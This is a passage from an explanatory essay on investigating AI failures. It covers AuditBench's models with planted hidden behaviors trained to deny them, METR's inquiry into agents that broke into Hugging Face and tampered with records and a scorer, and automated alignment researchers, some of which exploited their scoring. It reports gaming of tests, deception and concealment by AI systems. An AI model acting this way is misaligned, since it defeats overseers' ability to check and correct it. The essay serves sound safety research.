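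Human teams are also hard to reuse, because they cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering everybody or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training made the models less likely to admit to these behaviors when asked.

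Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the investigator. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. They ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a piece of raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
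| The model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The investigator writes the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic program that probes for bad behavior | 30.9% |
| Strengthening the model's internal representation of honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the three methods brought no improvement, often because the investigator hardly used them. The investigator never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

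Tools that examine or change the model's internal activity helped with some models, but the best of them did worse than the three methods with a helper. They did best on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and on average did worse than no tool on models trained most strongly against confession. Averaged over the tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the model had learned its secret.

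Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why good evidence often failed to help. In one case, the model was cheating on programming tasks by writing answers that worked only for the tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming competitions, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In other cases the evidence was misleading. Petri's summaries concentrated on dramatic dangers such as self-preservation. Investigators who read them spent much of their effort testing for those dangers and questioned the model about a third as often as investigators without the summaries.

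Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one from many possibilities is hard. The same difficulty limited Yoon and Hammer's hypothesis aid.

The success rates are weak evidence of how well an overseer would do with a new model. The investigator knew there was something to find, and every model had a planted behavior, so the test did not measure false alarms. A behavior that researchers add deliberately in a short period of extra training may also be easier to find than one that develops gradually. On the other hand, a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

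### Inferring motives from a written record

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers study why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigated this over six days at OpenAI's offices.

The investigators worked mainly from what the agents had written: about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning before each action, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them to follow how ideas passed from one agent to another. They concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from an interest in how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less from a wish to steal the answers.

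This is an intentional explanation, the kind people give for one another's behavior. The written evidence for it was unusually full. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The agents also seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although METR was not sure why. About 7% of the transcripts did contain small, obvious falsifications elsewhere in the record.

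The weak point was the reading of transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable." One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was plainly deceptive, and a second agent asked to review the case suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

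GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the break-in, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied but could not rule it out. It says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Some estimates also depended on definitions. METR estimated that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their own records, while earlier estimates with looser criteria, which included some other forms of tampering, were about 50%.

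METR could not confirm the motive by experiment because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. With access to the model, the researchers could have told new agents exactly how the scorer worked and checked whether they still pursued the attack.

The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behavior. METR has called for independent investigators to study such questions after serious incidents, including whether they can trace the behavior to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would fix the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

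### Who should do the reasoning

METR's researchers had to rely on AI agents because no person could have read all the evidence in time. An influential argument in human factors holds that people should not hand this kind of work over to machines. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, made that argument in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), which uses Rasmussen's levels to decide which tasks to automate.

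Cummings considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation, provided the sensors are reliable, because machines are fast and consistent. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if people have established and tested the rules. Knowledge-based reasoning belongs mainly to people, with machines helping to organize and filter the information. She adds a further level, expertise, for judgment under the greatest uncertainty. Her reason is that automation is brittle, meaning it can handle the conditions its designers thought of but performs poorly when something new happens and the information is incomplete.

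Cummings wrote before language models could plan and run experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a system that does much of the work she reserved for people. They gave it ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents could see one another's methods and results.

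The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each of three to five tests:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore gets zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

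The system improved the models on all ten failures. In every case, the top-ranked method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The system's methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which those researchers had made proposals. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

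The comparison with people is less one-sided than it looks. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents did so repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with some random error, the highest would be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, but they found that the agents performed no better or worse when started from a human researcher's idea.

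These results are evidence against a broad version of Cummings's argument. The agents devised, tried and revised plans well without guidance, which is knowledge-based work in Rasmussen's sense even when it relies on trial and error.

A narrower version of the claim still holds, because people had already done the first steps of Rasmussen's decision ladder by noticing each failure, naming it, deciding that it mattered and building tests for it. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in April 2025, and the difficulty was realizing that it needed one. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because an objective test, rather than fallible human judgment, could decide whether a method worked.

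For problems without such a test, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives several reasons to expect trouble. Training pushes AI agents toward the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which may not resemble human mistakes. Their solutions may also depend on arguments that people cannot evaluate. Because the agents share weights and training data, they are more likely than human colleagues to make the same mistake. In Chen's system, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code.

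The automated researchers can themselves fail in unforeseen ways. In another experiment, Anthropic had such agents study how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, and they exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic's staff had not anticipated. Anthropic concluded that the hard part of this research is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests.

### A working fix and an explanation a person holds

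Chen's agents produced fixes, but that does not mean anyone understood the failures. Before training began, each agent had to write a short paper giving its method, its reasons and enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. It could not change the paper after seeing the result, which prevented it from inventing a justification afterwards. The paper also gave people a record of the agent's reasoning.

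A reader of such a paper learns what the agent did and why it expected the method to work. A good score shows that the method works, but not that the agent's explanation is correct, since the method may work for another reason. To test the explanation, someone would have to change only the supposed cause and check that the failure changed too, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona. Without this test, the reader has only a new rule in Rasmussen's sense, which is useful until the situation changes, and nothing in the rule shows when that has happened.

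Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on correct answers, and a little over a hundred examples almost eliminated its malicious replies. Examples of secure code and of good health advice both worked. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health examples seem to have suppressed the broad misalignment without undoing its cause, which was what the model had learned about writing insecure code. Someone who tested only for malicious replies would have judged both repairs successful.

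A fix without an explanation is often good enough. OpenAI was right to withdraw the sycophantic update before it knew the cause, and Anthropic was right to remove suspect code from Sonnet 4. Broad testing can also partly substitute for an explanation by showing where a fix holds. Chen and colleagues found that methods generalized when developed against several tests but not when developed against only one. But all their tests concerned the failure the method was meant to fix. Only a person or system that knows why a fix works can predict what else it might affect, or recognize a new failure with the same cause.

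The table compares the real incidents with emergent misalignment, which researchers produced in experiments, and with Chen's ten known failures.

| Failure | What first showed it | What missed it | What the investigators reasoned from | Time taken | Did a test confirm the explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Testers' unease, then feedback after release | Automatic tests and a trial with users | The training history | 3 days to recognize it, 8 to publish a detailed account | Only that something in the update was responsible |
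| Three faults in Claude's software | Users' complaints | Benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases | How the software should work | 38 days from the first fault to the announcement of causes | Yes for the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5, but not on Sonnet 4 |
| Emergent misalignment | Malicious answers to unrelated questions | A misalignment test, when little of the training data was bad | Internal features before and after fine-tuning | About 4 months from the first report to the persona explanation | Yes, by steering in both directions |
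| Motives in the Hugging Face incident | The break-in | Not part of METR's investigation | The agents' written reasoning and messages | About 6 weeks from the break-in to METR's report | No, because METR could not query the main model |
| Chen's ten failures | Already known | Nothing, since tests existed for each | Published research and test scores | Up to 48 hours for each failure | The tests confirmed the fixes, not the reasons they worked |
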